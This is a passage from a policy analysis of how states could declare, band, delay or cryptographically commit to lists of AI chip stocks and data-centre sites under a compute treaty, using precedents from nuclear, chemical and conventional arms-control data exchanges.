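At about the same time, China began building two plants to extract plutonium from spent fuel, as the Sasakawa Peace Foundation points out. In 2022 an American defence official complained that China had stopped disclosing its civil plutonium stock, and said it should use IAEA reporting to show that it would not use the new plants for military purposes, Asia Business Daily reported. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Is Russia Helping China Expand Its Nuclear Weapons Program?* argues more cautiously that the end of reporting does not directly indicate a plan to make warheads, and may reflect a change in how China weighs the value of openness.

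That caution seems right, but the timing is still awkward, because China reported its total while the true figure was close to zero and stopped when it was likely to become significant. A lagging power might well do the same with its compute total. The other eight states had no remedy under the guidelines, since reporting was a voluntary policy that each government had announced for itself. The United States also failed to file for 2023, although it reported again for 2024.

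A state can also keep reporting but disclose less. Japan's Atomic Energy Commission used to break down its domestic plutonium data by facility and process. In *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as of Dec. 31, 2024)*, Matsukubo complains that since late 2022 the commission has combined the holdings of the country's main nuclear fuel company with those of the state research agency. He expects the figures to become more obscure if the large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho opens.

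### The troop figures in Vienna

No country had to give up plutonium because of what it declared. NATO and the Warsaw Pact held talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) in Vienna from 1973 to 1989, but they never agreed on the troop totals that would have determined how many soldiers each side sent home.

The talks covered troops in West Germany, the Low Countries, East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia. NATO wanted both alliances to come down to a common ceiling of about 700,000 ground troops. In November 1973 it gave figures of 925,000 for the East, nearly half of them Soviet, and 777,000 for itself, according to *Negotiating European Security* (Brady, 1981). The East gave no figures until June 1976, when it declared 805,000. By then NATO had raised its estimate of the Eastern forces to over 150,000 more than the East declared.

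| | Western estimate | Eastern declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw Pact ground troops, January 1976 | About 960,000 | 805,000 |
| Common ceiling | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Cut the East would have to make | More than 260,000 | 105,000 |

The two totals differed by about a fifth, but one implied a cut two and a half times as large as the other. The same would happen with any cap set a little below what a state already has. If a treaty capped State B at 2 million H100-equivalents and B declared 2.5 million, B would have to give up 500,000. If State A believed B had 3 million, it would demand a cut of 1 million, twice as large.

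A political argument lay behind the one about numbers. The Eastern side said that the two alliances were already equal, that both should therefore cut by the same percentage, and that NATO had invented the discrepancy to cause delay. In June 1978 the Eastern side accepted the ceiling of 700,000, on condition that NATO accepted its data. Accepting the data would have meant giving up about 155,000 of the reductions NATO wanted.

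#### Why a breakdown was needed

The Eastern figure may have been honest. Brady suggests that the two sides applied different rules. NATO counted everyone in an army uniform, while the East counted people who did jobs that ground forces normally do. A uniformed soldier who spent his service building railways could therefore be in NATO's total but not the East's, even if both sides reported honestly.

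Nobody could test this explanation with the totals alone. A gap of 150,000 men could come from deception, different definitions or a mistake by the other side's analysts, and a breakdown would have helped to distinguish these causes. In March 1978 both sides provided some detail, which showed that the gap was largest for Soviet and Polish forces. NATO then asked for figures for each division and a long discussion of counting rules.

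The East refused, saying that NATO was using the dispute to extract information about how Warsaw Pact forces were organised, and that NATO could not promise that the next level of detail would settle anything. Both complaints had some merit. A division-by-division list would have been useful to NATO's war planners, and the first breakdown had not closed the gap. The two sides' updated figures, as of January 1980, still differed by about 150,000.

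The Western estimates were also uncertain. Under declassified instructions released by the CIA, an American delegation was to object if an allied conference voted for totals materially higher than those agreed in June. According to another document from the CIA, the President authorised a private approach to Moscow to find out whether the West could postpone agreement on the data in return for reductions it could verify. Inspectors can verify a reduction by counting departing soldiers, without knowing how many remain. But the talks ended in February 1989 without a treaty.

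Days earlier, the Warsaw Pact had published new figures for a wider area. They showed 3.6 million Eastern troops and 3.7 million Western ones, while NATO had counted 3.1 million and 2.2 million. The difference again came mainly from a counting rule, as the Pact had included naval and air force personnel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*. The Pact declared 59,500 tanks, more than NATO's estimate of 51,500. The treaty that followed in 1990 limited tanks, artillery and other equipment, and required each state to report this equipment by unit and location.

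AI chips are more like tanks than soldiers in this respect, because each has a model number and a known speed. Two honest governments should therefore come much closer to the same total than NATO and the Warsaw Pact did. But they could still disagree about which chips to count, as with the railway soldier. State B might leave out chips used for weather forecasting while State A counted them. If B declared only a total, A would see a shortfall and could not tell why.

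If State A declared one figure for itself and its allies, B would also be unable to tell whether the chips were spread among ten countries or accumulating in A. A similar problem arose when NATO wanted one collective troop ceiling for each side, so that one member could make up for cuts by another. Until 1980, the East demanded national limits instead, because it feared that West Germany, which supplied almost half of NATO's troops in the area, would expand its army under a collective ceiling.

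### Production ranges for chemical plants

The best-established use of bands in arms control comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Many ordinary industrial chemicals can also help to make weapons. The treaty does not limit how much of these a country's factories may produce for peaceful purposes, but it makes governments declare the factories. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Verification Annex, Part VIII*, covers the chemicals on the treaty's Schedule 3, such as phosgene, which has large commercial uses and was also a poison gas in the First World War. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Verification Annex, Part IX*, covers a much wider group of organic chemicals. For both, governments state a plant's annual output as a range:

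| What the plant makes | Ranges in the treaty (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|
| A Schedule 3 chemical | 30 to 200; 200 to 1,000; 1,000 to 10,000; 10,000 to 100,000; above 100,000 |
| Other organic chemicals, for the whole site | Under 1,000; 1,000 to 10,000; above 10,000 |
| Organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Under 200; 200 to 1,000; 1,000 to 10,000; above 10,000 |

The ranges are wide, but a government must also give each site's name, owner and exact address, and for a Schedule 3 plant, the building. It also declares the country's total production, imports and exports of each Schedule 3 chemical. Only the individual plant's output is given as a range, presumably to protect the company from its competitors. Other member states can ask for the list, which includes the names, addresses and chemicals but not the ranges.

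A site must declare its output of a Schedule 3 chemical above 30 tonnes and is open to inspection above 200 tonnes, according to the UK government's *Annual past electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025). Because 200 tonnes is also a boundary between the declared ranges, the inspectorate can tell from the range alone whether it may visit.

Such wide ranges do little harm because there is no ceiling on output to enforce. A plant that makes 9,000 tonnes instead of 2,000 has broken no rule. Inspectors check that the plant does what its owner says and that it isn't making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most dangerous ones. A compute treaty that banned large training runs could use bands in the same way. State A would name its 60 sites and give a band for each, and inspectors would check what the chips were doing. If the band for an average site were 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents,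 A could install another 50,000 there without changing its declaration, but the ban would still apply to runs on the added chips.

The convention's inspection rules would need more adjustment than its bands. A country receives at most three visits a year plus 5% of its declared sites, up to a limit of 20. Under that formula, State A would get six visits and State B five. Even ten visits to B found at least one of four false entries only 70% of the time. Inspectors also give 120 hours' notice, which is too little time to strip the pipes from a chemical plant but enough for a determined owner to remove quite a few racks of chips.

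### How much a band hides

A state that wants to conceal the capability gap would instead declare its national total as a band. How well this works depends on how wide the bands are and where their edges fall. If one band covers 1 to 10 million H100-equivalents, State A and State B both declare that band, and their declarations don't show which is ahead. If the bands double (1 to 2 million, 2 to 4 million and so on), B declares 2 to 4 million and A declares 8 to 16 million. A must then have between 2 times (8 ÷ 4) and 8 times (16 ÷ 2) as much compute as B.

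There is a general rule. If the top of every band is *w* times the bottom, and the two states are *k* bands apart, the ratio of their stocks lies between *w*ᵏ⁻¹ and *w*ᵏ⁺¹. For doubling bands that are two apart, this gives 2¹ and 2³. The last two columns below show how much each state could add without leaving its band:

| Top of band ÷ bottom | B's band (millions) | A's band (millions) | A's stock ÷ B's stock | B could add | A could add |
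|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1–10 | 1–10 | 0.1 to 10 | 7.5 million | 1 million |
| 2 | 2–4 | 8–16 | 2 to 8 | 1.5 million | 7 million |
| 1.5 | 2.25–3.4 | 7.6–11.4 | 2.25 to 5.1 | 0.9 million | 2.4 million |

The true ratio is 3.6. Doubling bands confirm that B is well behind, but not whether the gap is modest or enormous. B's government may not prefer them to an exact figure, since anyone who wants to make B look weak can quote the highest ratio the bands allow, which is 8.

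Moving the edges of the bands can matter as much as changing their width. Tenfold bands could equally well run from 300,000 to 3 million and from 3 million to 30 million. B would then fall in the lower band and A in the upper, and both sides could see from the declarations that A was ahead. Negotiators who know their own stock and can guess the other side's will therefore argue about where the edges go, and each side will learn something about the other's stock from its proposals.

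### Crossing into a new band

Even the tenfold band would not hide A's lead for long. If A's stock doubles every year, it will grow from 9 million to 10 million in about eight weeks, and A's next declaration would be "10 to 100 million". B, growing by half each year, would take nearly three and a half years to reach the same band. For most of that time, the declarations would show that A was ahead, but its lead could be anything from almost nothing to a factor of a hundred.

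When a state moves up a band, its declaration briefly reveals more than the band suggests. Suppose declarations are due every quarter and B knows that A's stock grows by about 19% a quarter, the rate that doubles it in a year. If A moves into the band that starts at 10 million, B can infer that A had less than 10 million three months ago and so has no more than 11.9 million now. B then knows A's stock to within 19%, even though the band spans a factor of ten.

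Narrow bands make this happen more often. A state whose stock doubles every year moves up a band about every 3.3 years if each band spans a factor of ten, but every year if each spans a factor of two. With factor-of-two bands, the time between crossings is the stock's doubling time, so B could make a fair estimate of A's growth rate from the dates alone.

Overlapping bands would make it harder to tell when a state's stock had crossed from one band to the next. If one band ran from 1 to 12 million and the next from 10 to 100 million, A could switch at any point between 10 and 12 million, and B would not know which. The treaty could also let states change bands only once a year. At A's rate of growth, B would then know only that A's stock was between 10 and 20 million when it moved to the higher band. Either change would make it harder to tell whether a declaration was false.

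#### Staying just below the line

States will want to avoid crossing a boundary if doing so has consequences. These may be legal, like the inspections that begin at 200 tonnes in the chemical treaty, or political, if a higher band would cause alarm abroad. A government near the edge could postpone deliveries until after the reporting date, or move chips to a friendly country for the last week of December. The plutonium form prevents one version of this by keeping material in the sender's total until it arrives in another country. Moving a working cluster is expensive, so a government would be more likely to leave new chips in their crates and call them stock for resale, though the draft treaty would count those chips.

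A lagging power may have the opposite motive and want to seem stronger than it is, as Khrushchev did when he exaggerated Soviet missile strength. If State B had 3.9 million H100-equivalents, it could hurry to buy another 100,000 and declare a band of 4 to 8 million. Anyone who took the middle of the band as a guide would think that B had 6 million. Once rivals expect such behaviour, they will assume that A is near the top of its band and B near the bottom, and the bands would then make the gap look wider than it is.

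### What a wide band lets a state hide

If a state declares an exact total, any undeclared chip makes the declaration false, even if nobody can prove it, whereas a declared band stays true unless undeclared chips push the real total above its upper limit. State B, with 2.5 million H100-equivalents and a declared band of 1 to 10 million, could build 75 secret clusters of 100,000 without making its declaration false. With doubling bands, it could build 15 and State A could build 70.

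Which side gains the most room depends on where each is within its band. The tenfold band gives B more room because A is close to the top, but the doubling bands give A more, because A is near the bottom of its band and 8 to 16 million is a much wider range in absolute terms than 2 to 4 million. A band that left room for no more than one hidden cluster would have to be only 100,000 wide, about 1% of A's stock, and would hide almost nothing.

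The room within a band adds to the errors in supply accounting described earlier. B might know A's stock to within 15%, which is accurate enough to seriously test a declared figure of 9 million. The same accuracy would hardly test a declared band of 8 to 16 million, because A could add 5 million chips to a stock of 9 million and B's best estimate would still fall comfortably inside the band.

A band loses much less if its upper edge is the legal limit. Under a cap of 10 million chips, a declaration of "no more than 10 million" gives the rival the information it is entitled to, and becomes false if the country exceeds the cap by even one chip. A and B could both file this declaration, but a country that was cheating would file it too, so someone would still have to see the exact figures and the sites behind them.

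## Delaying the data or limiting who sees it

A state that has to file exact figures and a site list can still negotiate how long the other side must wait to receive them and who may read them.

### How much a delay hides

If a stock grows by a factor *g* each year, figures that are *d* months old show this fraction of the present stock:

1 / g^(d/12)

State A's stock doubles every year, so *g* is 2, and six-month-old figures show 71% of what A has now. Real growth may be faster. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. At that rate, six-month-old figures show only 55% of the present stock.

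| Age of the figures | Stock grows by half each year (State B) | Stock doubles each year (State A) | Stock grows 3.3-fold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 97% | 94% | 91% |
| 3 months | 90% | 84% | 74% |
| 6 months | 82% | 71% | 55% |
| 12 months | 67% | 50% | 30% |
| 24 months | 44% | 25% | 9% |

The 3.3-fold rate is for the whole world, and the rates for the United States and China may differ from it. Export controls have probably slowed China's growth.

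A delay hides more of a fast-growing stock than of a slow-growing one. A one-year delay would hide half of State A's stock, but State B would need a delay of about 20 months to hide half of its own. Applying the same delay to both therefore makes the gap look narrower. Year-old figures would show 4.5 million H100-equivalents for A and about 1.7 million for B, a ratio of 2.7 to 1 instead of the current 3.6 to 1.

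B's analysts would not believe this ratio for long. If they know that A's stock has doubled every year, they can double the old figure. But the delay does hide a change in A's growth rate. If A had tripled its stock over the past year, to 13.5 million, and B had assumed another doubling, B's estimate would be 4.5 million too low, which is nearly twice B's own stock.

If compute were frozen, delaying the data would no longer hide the size of the stock. Growth would stop, so *g* would fall to 1 and the formula would give 100% however old the figures were.

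A delayed site list can also hide the locations of a larger share of A's compute than of its sites. Suppose that 12 of A's 60 sites opened in the past year and took all of its new chips. The year-old list would give the other 48 addresses but omit half of A's compute, in buildings that average 375,000 H100-equivalents. These would be A's most valuable sites, but each would draw more than 500 megawatts, and B would probably have seen them being built in satellite images.

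### How late is too late

How much a delay matters depends on how quickly a state could misuse its chips. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days and one of 10²⁴ in about three hours.

The interval between declarations adds to the delay. With quarterly declarations and a six-month delay, B might not learn of a new cluster until nine months after it opened. By then the cluster could have finished more than 20 runs of 10²⁶ operations. Even with the draft's 90-day updates and no delay, it could finish seven such runs before B learned of it.

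A list of hardware doesn't have to arrive quite this quickly, because a state must install its chips before it can use them. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set up 100,000 Nvidia chips in a disused factory in Memphis in 122 days, by its own account. A government working in secret would probably take longer. Adding 12 days for the training run to xAI's 122 gives about four and a half months from the start of work to a finished model, so a list that is never more than three months old might still give some warning.

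Information about how a cluster is used goes out of date much faster. The operator of a declared cluster could switch it from permitted work to a banned run within hours, without building anything. A periodic report would reach the other side too late, so inspectors would need monitoring equipment at the site.

The IAEA has long had to decide how late is too late for nuclear material. It plans its inspections around "timeliness goals", which are target times for detecting that a state has diverted roughly enough material for one bomb. Each goal depends on how long the state would need to turn that material into bomb parts. The last column below adds a rough counterpart in compute, which is an analogy and no part of the agency's system:

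| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Timeliness goal | Counterpart in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | One to three weeks | One month | A working training cluster |
| The same materials in spent fuel | One to three months | Three months | Chips that serve customers and need new links before they can train a large model |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | Three to twelve months | One year | Chips in store, with no building ready for them |

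The goals match these times only in order of magnitude. A state that diverted plutonium metal might finish its bomb parts in seven to ten days, but the agency allows itself a month to detect the diversion. Critics have long called the goals too slow for this reason. Copying them for compute would be worse, because a month is too long when a run takes 12 days and far too long when it takes three hours.

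The agency's flexibility is easier to copy. Once it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, it can relax the three-month goal for spent fuel to a year, because a state that cheated would also need a secret plant to extract the plutonium. A compute treaty could start with short delays and allow longer ones once the inspectorate was satisfied that it knew of nearly all the chips.

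A delay also does much less harm if it applies only to some recipients. State A could send the inspectorate its current list and send State B last year's. The inspectors would still get early warning, but B would have to trust them to pass it on.

### What START I kept from the public

The START I treaty, which Washington and Moscow signed on 31 July 1991, gave different readers data of different ages. Under Article VIII, in the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*, each side could publish all the listed data that had been current on 1 September 1990, so the figures open to the public were already eleven months old at signature.

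The two governments gave each other much fresher data. Each had to send a complete update within 30 days of the end of every six-month period, according to the text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. Between updates, the U.S. State Department's *Notification Protocol* required them to report each change within five days, including the location and its coordinates. The receiving side had to acknowledge a message within one hour.

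They also exchanged scale diagrams of the sites open to inspection. The U.S. State Department's *Annex J to the MOU* required these to show boundaries, road and rail entrances, and reference points with coordinates.

Neither side could publish coordinates or diagrams without the other's consent. The governments applied this strictly. Years later, a U.S. Department of Defense web page listing the decisions of the treaty's joint commission still marked "Corrections to Coordinate Data" as confidential. Under a separate rule, in the U.S. State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*, only the side that had supplied data from missile test flights could make them public. But Article VIII let each government share treaty data with any of its own officials who needed them for treaty work.

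### New START and the dispute over publication

New START took effect on 5 February 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017). It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all. Article VII of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* set out who could publish what:

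| Data | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Totals for both sides | Public, twice a year | Either side could publish three totals for each country |
| A state's own detailed data | Publishable | Publishable |
| The other side's detailed data | Washington released an unclassified version on request | Only with the other side's agreement |
| Coordinates and site diagrams | Barred unless both agreed | Barred unless both agreed |
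| Unique identifiers of weapons | Not named in the treaty's own publication clause | Barred unless both agreed |

The ban on publishing coordinates and identifiers had no exception for a state's own weapons, so it seems to have covered those too.

In the worked case, the New START rules would let either government publish the totals of 9 million and 2.5 million chips. State A could also publish its own regional chip counts, but not State B's. Addresses and serial numbers would stay between the two governments. A lagging power would probably want to change the rule on totals, because it lets its rival announce the 3.6-to-1 ratio.

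#### Six numbers

Outsiders noticed at once that they would get less data. Hans Kristensen wrote in *New START Data Exchange* that the two sides had published totals twice a year between 1994 and 2009, and that Washington had also given the fuller document, with data on each weapon and facility, to anyone who asked. People told him that Russian objections had kept that document from being published outright. In March 2011 an American official told him that all the new exchanges were classified. Some very general numbers might be released, but not for at least six months.

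In May, the Federation of American Scientists sent a letter of protest with three former American officials: Linton Brooks, a former chief START negotiator; Jack Matlock, a former ambassador to Moscow; and William Perry, a former defence secretary. According to Kristensen, they argued that publishing the data had countered rumours and distrust, and that other nuclear states would be harder to bring into arms control if the two largest became more secretive.

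The first release, in June, had only three numbers for each country. It listed 521 deployed Russian missiles and bombers, compared with 630 in the last count under the old treaty, but did not break the total down by type. Kristensen complained in *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* that it was now impossible to see which missiles Russia had cut.

By December the United States had changed course and published its own detailed data, current on 1 September. Russia did not publish its breakdown. The US data showed 448 deployed land-based missiles, 249 on submarines and 125 deployed bombers. They also showed that three of the 14 missile submarines had no missiles aboard and a fourth was only partly loaded, which a total would have hidden. That left ten ready to deploy, when analysts normally assumed twelve, as Kristensen (2011) pointed out. Compute figures for each site would similarly show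 which data centres were half empty or out of action.

The secrecy can reasonably be defended, because the treaty existed to reassure two governments and both had the full data. But the letter's point about other countries probably applies more strongly to compute than to missiles. Many other states host data centres or make parts for them, and they would want some evidence before joining an agreement. Independent researchers who already track the largest sites could also challenge a published figure that looked wrong.

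#### When the exchange stopped

On 28 February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia formally told the United States that it was suspending data exchanges and inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Inspection visits had already stopped in 2020, when both sides agreed to halt them because of the pandemic. Before that, inspectors made 18 visits a year to check the data, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*.

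Washington said in March that it would withhold its data too, but in May it published totals of 1,419 deployed warheads, 662 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all, according to The Moscow Times' *Pressing Russia, U.S. Shares Nuclear Warhead Data Under Treaty*. The State Department called the release voluntary and said that openness between nuclear states made misperception and costly arms competitions less likely. Russia supplied no figures in return.

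Releasing the three totals carried little risk, because they gave Moscow no targets and Washington still withheld the details for each base. As this case shows, one advantage of keeping separate versions for separate readers is that, when relations break down, a state can stop sending the sensitive version and keep publishing the harmless one.

Losing Russia's details hurt the United States more. The State Department reported no sign that Russia had broken out of the limits, according to NTI's *The End of New START*, but for three years running it could not confirm that Russia was keeping to the warhead limit. Analysts can count silos and submarines from satellite images, but not the warheads inside a missile's nose cone. Data centres pose the same difficulty, because the images show the building and the cooling equipment but not the chips.

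New START expired on 5 February 2026, and nothing binding has replaced its limits or its data exchange. Russia says it will respect the old limits as long as the United States does not exceed them, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026), but neither side is now required by the treaty to share the figures that would show whether the United States has exceeded them. On 19 November Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that their statement set out no steps towards limits.

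New START has expired, and Article VII does not say that its ban on publishing coordinates still applies. Both governments still have good reasons to keep the coordinates secret, but a compute treaty would need to close this gap, because a state that hands over a list of data centres will want a promise of secrecy for as long as the buildings exist. Under New START, either side could also have withdrawn on three months' notice, and the withdrawal clause did not require it to return the information it had received.

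### The European Union's data-centre database

The European Union already collects energy policy data on individual data centres and publishes only aggregates. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation require operators to report every year on each site with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment. That is enough for a few hundred H100s, far too few for satellites to find. Operators report data including power capacity, energy use and water use, but not how many AI chips they have.

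The public sees totals and averages for each country and for the whole Union. The regulation requires the European Commission and national governments to keep each site's figures confidential, on the ground that they affect the operators' commercial interests. The directive, however, requires operators to make the same kinds of information public unless the law protects it as a business secret. Critics argue that the blanket confidentiality rule conflicts with the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives people a right to environmental information.

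Confidentiality has not brought complete reporting. Only about a third of the eligible sites appear to have reported in the first round. Outsiders can't help much to find the rest, because people who live near a large data centre have no public list to check it against. An inspectorate that kept a compute register secret would have the same problem, unless it let people report a building without telling them whether it was on the list.

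The directive also exempts data centres that exclusively serve defence or civil protection. That is probably acceptable for an energy database, but in a compute treaty the same exemption would let a state move its most worrying work to a site it described as military.

### When the rival is the reader

The START rules kept site coordinates from the public, but each government gave its own to the country most likely to attack those sites. This kind of secrecy protects against threats other than the rival, by keeping a convenient target list from terrorists, criminals and hostile third countries. It can also spare a lagging government embarrassment, because newspapers and opposition politicians in the rival country cannot quote figures they haven't seen.

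Sharing a site list only with the rival's government does not keep it from the rival's military planners. If State A sends its 60 site addresses to State B's foreign ministry, A should assume that B's military has them the same day. A treaty could forbid military use of the list, but A could not check that B obeyed. Letting B's officials read the list only in a guarded room would just delay the military getting it, since an official who memorised five addresses on each visit would have all 60 after twelve visits. A reading room might better protect a lagging power that fears having its smuggled chips traced, because serial numbers are harder to memorise.

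In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations and to tell each other the latitude and longitude of every one. They have exchanged lists each 1 January since 1992, through several crises and some fighting, and they keep the contents from the public. The lists are meant to protect the installations by identifying the places that the other side has promised not to attack.

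Two AI powers could make the same promise about declared data centres. It would matter most in a limited conflict, where each side still wanted the other to show restraint, and much less if one side believed a declared site was about to give its rival a decisive advantage. India and Pakistan don't inspect each other's installations, so their arrangement doesn't show that either list is complete.

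### Giving the list to an inspectorate

An inspectorate can keep the site list from the rival. States under IAEA safeguards send their nuclear accounts to the agency, which checks them and normally tells other governments its conclusions without handing over the accounts. A compute inspectorate might tell State B that State A has no more than 10 million H100-equivalents, and that inspectors visited 15 of A's sites and found no false entries, without giving B any addresses or the exact total.

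B would then have to rely heavily on the inspectorate, because it could not find unlisted buildings by comparing the list with its own intelligence. The treaty could let B submit the coordinates of a suspicious site and have the inspectorate answer only "declared" or "not declared". It would have to limit the number of questions, because otherwise B could reconstruct the list by asking about every large building in the country. With 20 questions a year, B could confirm at most a third of A's addresses in the first year, and only if every guess was correct.

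The draft treaty does not offer this protection, because its inspectorate must pass everything it receives to both Washington and Beijing. In that respect it works more like a bilateral exchange in which a third party does the inspecting.

| | Bilateral exchange | List held by an inspectorate |
|---|---|---|
| What the rival receives | The full list | Conclusions, and perhaps answers about single sites |
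| Whom each state must trust | The rival, not to misuse the list | The inspectorate, to keep secrets and report honestly |
| Use of the rival's own intelligence | Direct comparison with the list | Only through the inspectorate |
| If one side stops reporting | The other will probably stop too | The other can carry on, though its rival no longer does |
| What one theft could expose | One country's list | Both countries' lists |

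#### What is known of leaks

The arrangement is safe only if an inspectorate can keep the data secret. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets detailed secrecy rules for its inspectorate. A special commission settles disputes over breaches, and staff sign secrecy agreements that bind them until five years after they leave, though the address of a data centre would need to stay secret for longer.

The clean record that Baker cites for IAEA inspectors now looks less reassuring. In a May 2025 report, the agency complained that Iran had collected and analysed its highly confidential documents. This was a state under investigation apparently obtaining its investigators' papers, not a rival stealing a site list, but it shows that the earlier record doesn't prove the agency's files are secure.

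Inspectorates outside Iraq have also attracted spies. In April 2018 Dutch intelligence caught four Russian military intelligence officers in The Hague trying to break into the wireless network of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the inspectorate for the Chemical Weapons Convention, with equipment in a hired car. The Dutch expelled them.

A state can also leak its own list. In 2009 the US Government Printing Office accidentally put online a 266-page declaration that officials had prepared for the IAEA and marked highly confidential. It described hundreds of American civilian nuclear sites and programmes. Officials later said that much of the material was already public, so the damage was probably small. The IAEA was not at fault, and no confidentiality rule there would have prevented the leak.

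These cases don't show how often data leaks, because they include only the leaks that somebody discovered, and a spy who copied a list would have good reason to hide it. A file containing every large data centre in the United States and China would also be a far more attractive target than most of what inspectorates hold now, so a good past record is only modestly reassuring.

The inspectorate could reduce the risk by holding less data. It might keep the size and type of every site on file but learn an address only after choosing that site for a visit. The only addresses a thief could get would then be those of sites already chosen, perhaps ten out of 60 in the first year. State A would keep the other 50. It would have to fix all the addresses in advance, for instance in a sealed declaration, so that it could not alter an entry after learning which sites the inspectors had chosen.

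## Committing to a full site list and opening it in stages

State A could keep its list of 60 sites to itself and publish only a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the list's contents without revealing them. When it later revealed an entry, anyone could check that the entry had been on the list when the code was published. Researchers call this a cryptographic escrow and developed it mainly for nuclear weapons. The fullest version is a response to North Korea's refusal to hand over any list.

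### North Korea's target-list problem

During negotiations with North Korea over its nuclear weapons in 2018, American officials led by National Security Advisor John Bolton insisted on a detailed written account of the country's warheads, missiles and production sites. North Korea refused to provide one without a permanent peace treaty. Its leader, Kim Jong Un, reportedly said that such an account would amount to giving an enemy a list of targets (Kile, *North Korean–US nuclear diplomacy*).

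That October, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo asked Kim for at least part of the list, and Kim refused again. According to Asia News Network's *North Korea playing hardball with nuclear weapons list* (2018), Kim said that without trust, the Americans "would only call it untrustworthy" and demand another. The US government later said it would not insist on a complete list before the next summit.

Kim therefore feared both that the United States would use an honest list to attack him and that it would not believe the list. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) deals mainly with the fear of attack. In its scenario, North Korean diplomats arrive at the talks with a single code on a piece of paper. The code would commit their government to a complete database of its nuclear and missile programmes, but the Americans could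 not read any of the database until North Korea began opening entries.

### How a state seals a list

The code comes from a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a string of fixed length, typically 256 bits, called a hash. The same text always produces the same hash, but changing one digit produces a completely different hash. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the text, which keeps the host's secrets safe.

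Nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same hash, so State B cannot feasibly prepare two matching entries for one site, one listing 62,500 H100-equivalents and the other 162,500, and later open whichever suits it. Finding such a pair by brute force would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. The whole Bitcoin network, which computes roughly 10²¹ hashes a second, would need about ten billion years.

A hash protects a text much less if an opponent can guess the text. If an entry contained only a location and a chip count, with 8 million possible locations and 5,000 possible counts, State A could use a single modern graphics chip to hash all 40 billion combinations and look for matches in under a minute. State B would therefore add a long random number, called a salt, to each entry before hashing it, so that A would have to guess the salt as well.

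Hashing the whole list at once would fix its contents, but B would then have to reveal the whole list to prove that any one entry was on it. Philippe and colleagues avoid this with a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one. With State B's 40 sites, it would work like this:

1. B writes 40 site entries and 24 blank ones, gives each its own salt and hashes them all. The 64 results are the leaves of the tree.
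2. B joins the leaves in pairs and hashes each pair, leaving 32 hashes. It repeats this to get 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally one, called the root.
3. B publishes the root and keeps everything else secret.

To open entry 23, B gives State A the entry, its salt and six other hashes. A hashes the entry with its salt, joins the result to the hash of entry 24 and hashes the pair. It repeats this step with the hashes covering entries 21–22, 17–20, 25–32, 1–16 and 33–64 in turn. If the final result matches the published root, entry 23 was on the original list. The six hashes total only 192 bytes and reveal nothing about the other sites. The blank entries need salts too, because otherwise they would all have the same hash and A would recognise them.

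#### Opening an entry in layers

An entry can contain sealed parts. In the North Korean example, the outer layer gives a site's type, coordinates and status. It also contains the hash of an inner layer, which lists the warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium there. North Korea could reveal where a site was and wait until shortly before an inspection to reveal what it held. The outer layer also includes a random number from the inspectors, which proves that North Korea sealed the entry after receiving the number.

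For a data centre, the outer layer might give the address, the next layer the number and types of chips, and the innermost layer their serial numbers. A lagging power that feared its smuggled chips would be traced could keep the serial numbers sealed the longest. Information about use could also go in an inner layer, since Baker and colleagues consider declaring how compute is used more sensitive than declaring who owns it.

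The layers may be more useful for data centres than for missile bases. Satellites can already find most of the largest data centres, so a state reveals little by opening their addresses, and it can keep the contents sealed.

### One leaf for every place on the map

The 64-leaf tree has a weakness. If State A spots a suspicious building and asks whether it is on the list, B can easily prove that it is by opening the right entry. But to prove that it isn't, B would have to open all 64 entries, because an entry's position in the tree has nothing to do with the site's location.

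Philippe and colleagues solve this by laying a grid over the map and giving every point its own leaf. Their grid for North Korea covers 6 degrees of latitude by 7 degrees of longitude, with points one minute (a sixtieth of a degree) apart, which makes 6 × 7 × 60² = 151,200 points. A point's coordinates, written as 18 binary digits, give the path from the root to its leaf, so opening a leaf takes 18 other hashes. Each leaf contains either a sealed site entry or a sealed statement that there is no site. They expected North Korea to declare only 100 to 200 sites, so nearly all the leaves would be empty.

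A similar grid over China would have about 8 million points and need 24 hashes to open a leaf, which an ordinary computer could handle. Some leaves would have to hold several entries because each point covers roughly 3 square kilometres and data centres are often close together.

With the grid, an inspector can challenge a location by naming its coordinates. The host opens the leaf for those coordinates and proves whether the site is on the list. If it is, both sides can wait for a later inspection to check the contents. If it isn't, the host must accept a special inspection to show that nothing forbidden is happening there. Philippe and colleagues argue that the risk of such a challenge gives the host a reason to list every site from the start.

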